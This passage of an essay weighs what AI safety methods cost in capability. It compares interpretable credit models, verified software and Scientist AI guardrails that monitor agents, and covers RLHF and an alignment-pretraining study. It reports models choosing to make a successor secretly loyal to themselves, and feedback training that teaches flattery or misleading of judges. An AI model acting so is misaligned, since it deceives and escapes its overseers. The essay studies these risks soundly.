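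The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a more general reason for pessimism in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts by itself. Gwern's economic argument is that waiting for the person slows the work down. If an employee needs five minutes to approve each suggestion, a tool can complete 96 actions in an eight-hour day, whereas an agent that acts once a second completes 28,800. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can learn to choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about each part of a problem, and this improves their answers too.

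Hubinger and colleagues partly answer this by considering systems that only predict, such as one that predicts what a group of skilled researchers would write after a year's work. Such a system can produce plans by predicting human planners, and it can still learn to manage its own attention, since good prediction requires that. They are less confident about written reasoning, because the best way for an AI to divide up a problem may differ from the human way. A system that imitates human reasoning could therefore waste its strengths, which they call a serious problem. They also concede that their approach cannot compete at capability levels beyond what any group of people could achieve. That limit is no longer remote, since Ammann writes that AI already codes at superhuman levels in narrow settings.

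The record on tabular data hardly tests Gwern's argument, because a lender can use a readable model without giving up automation. A scorecard can approve thousands of loans an hour without human help. Interpretability restricts a model's form, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor is also designed not to pursue goals. That second restriction could make a system much less useful, even if the first doesn't reduce its usefulness at all.

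LawZero can avoid some of this competition by using Scientist AI to check other companies' agents. The guardrail would then add to the agent's cost instead of replacing the agent. Much would depend on false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless steps to finish a task and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is

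1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Few customers would accept that. With one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the chance falls to 2 per cent. The guardrail must also correctly interpret what the agent is doing, which becomes harder if agents improve faster than the guardrail does.

ARIA has found another way to avoid competing with frontier models. An unconstrained model can write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. People don't need to trust the model, because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof. Researchers working on readable models similarly used black-box boosted trees to speed up the search for an optimal small tree, and users rely only on the small tree.

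Under this arrangement, progress at the frontier makes safety easier to achieve. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want such tasks for training, because a proof must cover every case, so it is harder to fake than a passed test. But the method works only where people can write down precisely what they want, as they can for a firewall but hardly for advice to a government minister.

### Where the comparison breaks down

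A readable model and a guaranteed-safe one provide different kinds of assurance. A person can read a scorecard and judge whether it makes sense, while a verifier can prove a stated property of a system even if the system is far too large to read. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to build models in which auditors can trace a decision to particular internal parts. They accept that this trades off against "raw capacity", though they suggest that such models might lose no capability. Tracing past decisions, however many, would not prove how the model will make future ones.

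The two kinds of assurance share a weakness. Doctors who edit a pneumonia model can guarantee that asthma raises the score, but not that the new score is right. Similarly, a verified controller is only as good as its specification and world model. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specification and world model as machines take over the proofs, so people will have to review both carefully. That review is much like reading a scorecard and needs the same scarce experts.

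A more serious difference is that simple models matched complex ones on tabular data mainly where noise hid the finer patterns or the risk was close to a sum of separate effects. Most frontier tasks are unlike this. A program either works or fails, and writing one requires vast knowledge. Interpretable models for images and language usually lost accuracy or needed much more computing. The results on credit data are therefore no reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes in programming or scientific research.

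Formal methods face a similar problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable program synthesis, which turns part of what a network has learned into formally verified code, and classes it as a form of capability reduction. A physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. If constraints turn out to reduce performance only slightly on some frontier tasks, it will be because people can state those tasks briefly, not because the tasks are noisy.

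The incentives differ too. A lender whose model misjudges borrowers loses its own money, which gives it some reason to find faults, though it does not bear the harm to people it wrongly refuses. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders. A developer that considers only its own costs will accept a safety constraint if

tax < s × p × H,

where H is the total harm, p is how much the constraint reduces its probability, and s is the share of the harm that the developer would bear. Suppose the tax is $1 billion, the harm is $1 trillion and the constraint reduces its probability by one percentage point. Society gains $10 billion on average. But if bankruptcy would limit the developer's share to 5 per cent, the constraint is worth only $500 million to the developer, which will reject it. These figures are invented, but the gap between private and social benefit makes rules more important here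 than in credit. It may also be harder to pass such rules. Congress heard about people who had been refused loans without a reason, whereas the victims of a catastrophe can't complain until it has happened.

A safe system does not have to outcompete others in every field, which may help its chances. The 2HELPS2B seizure score is useful to hospitals even though deep learning dominates medical imaging. Verified software could likewise succeed in power grids, and Scientist AI could succeed at monitoring agents, even if other systems write most of the world's code and letters.

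Success in a niche may not be enough to reduce catastrophic risk, though. A black box that chooses advertisements doesn't harm a patient whose doctor uses a readable score, but a dangerous agent could harm people who never chose to use it. A safe system used only in a niche therefore helps the wider public mainly if it can protect people from unsafe systems, for instance by blocking an agent's harmful actions or making software harder to attack. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is a bet on this kind of protection.

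### What developers have paid for safety so far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known safety method in wide use, spread because it made the product better. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which often continued a user's text instead of following instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, this training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original GPT-3.

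The method made models worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, though mixing ordinary text into the training removed much of the loss. The gain in usefulness was far larger, so the method was a net benefit to a company selling an assistant. By January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues could call it the state of the art for drawing out a language model's abilities. Interpretable models for tabular data rarely had such an advantage, because customers could not see that a scorecard was better.

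Usefulness is an unreliable guide to safety, however. Bengio and colleagues object that training on human feedback rewards a model for its effect on the people judging it, which can teach it to flatter or mislead them. Scientist AI's design therefore excludes this kind of reward, even though it is what made the method popular.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-offs of a method aimed more directly at safety. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. In one version, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The table shows how often each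 model chose the misaligned action before any further training. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

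The benefit lasted through the usual later training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on the good examples chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The method lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. It was also easy to implement, because adding the documents during only the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit.

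A loss of 4 points is small, but a company competing for first place on such tests would notice it. The models were also far below frontier size, and choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

Other measured tradeoffs vary widely. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that training reasoning models to be safer made them worse at reasoning, an effect they called a "safety tax". OpenAI's sparse language models, which have most connections removed, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones. The less demanding methods change how a model tends to behave but don't let anyone check a particular decision. The sparse models let researchers trace some of the computation, but they need more computing than any commercial developer would pay for. A credit scorecard can be checkable without a large sacrifice in performance or computing,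 but no frontier language model yet offers that combination.
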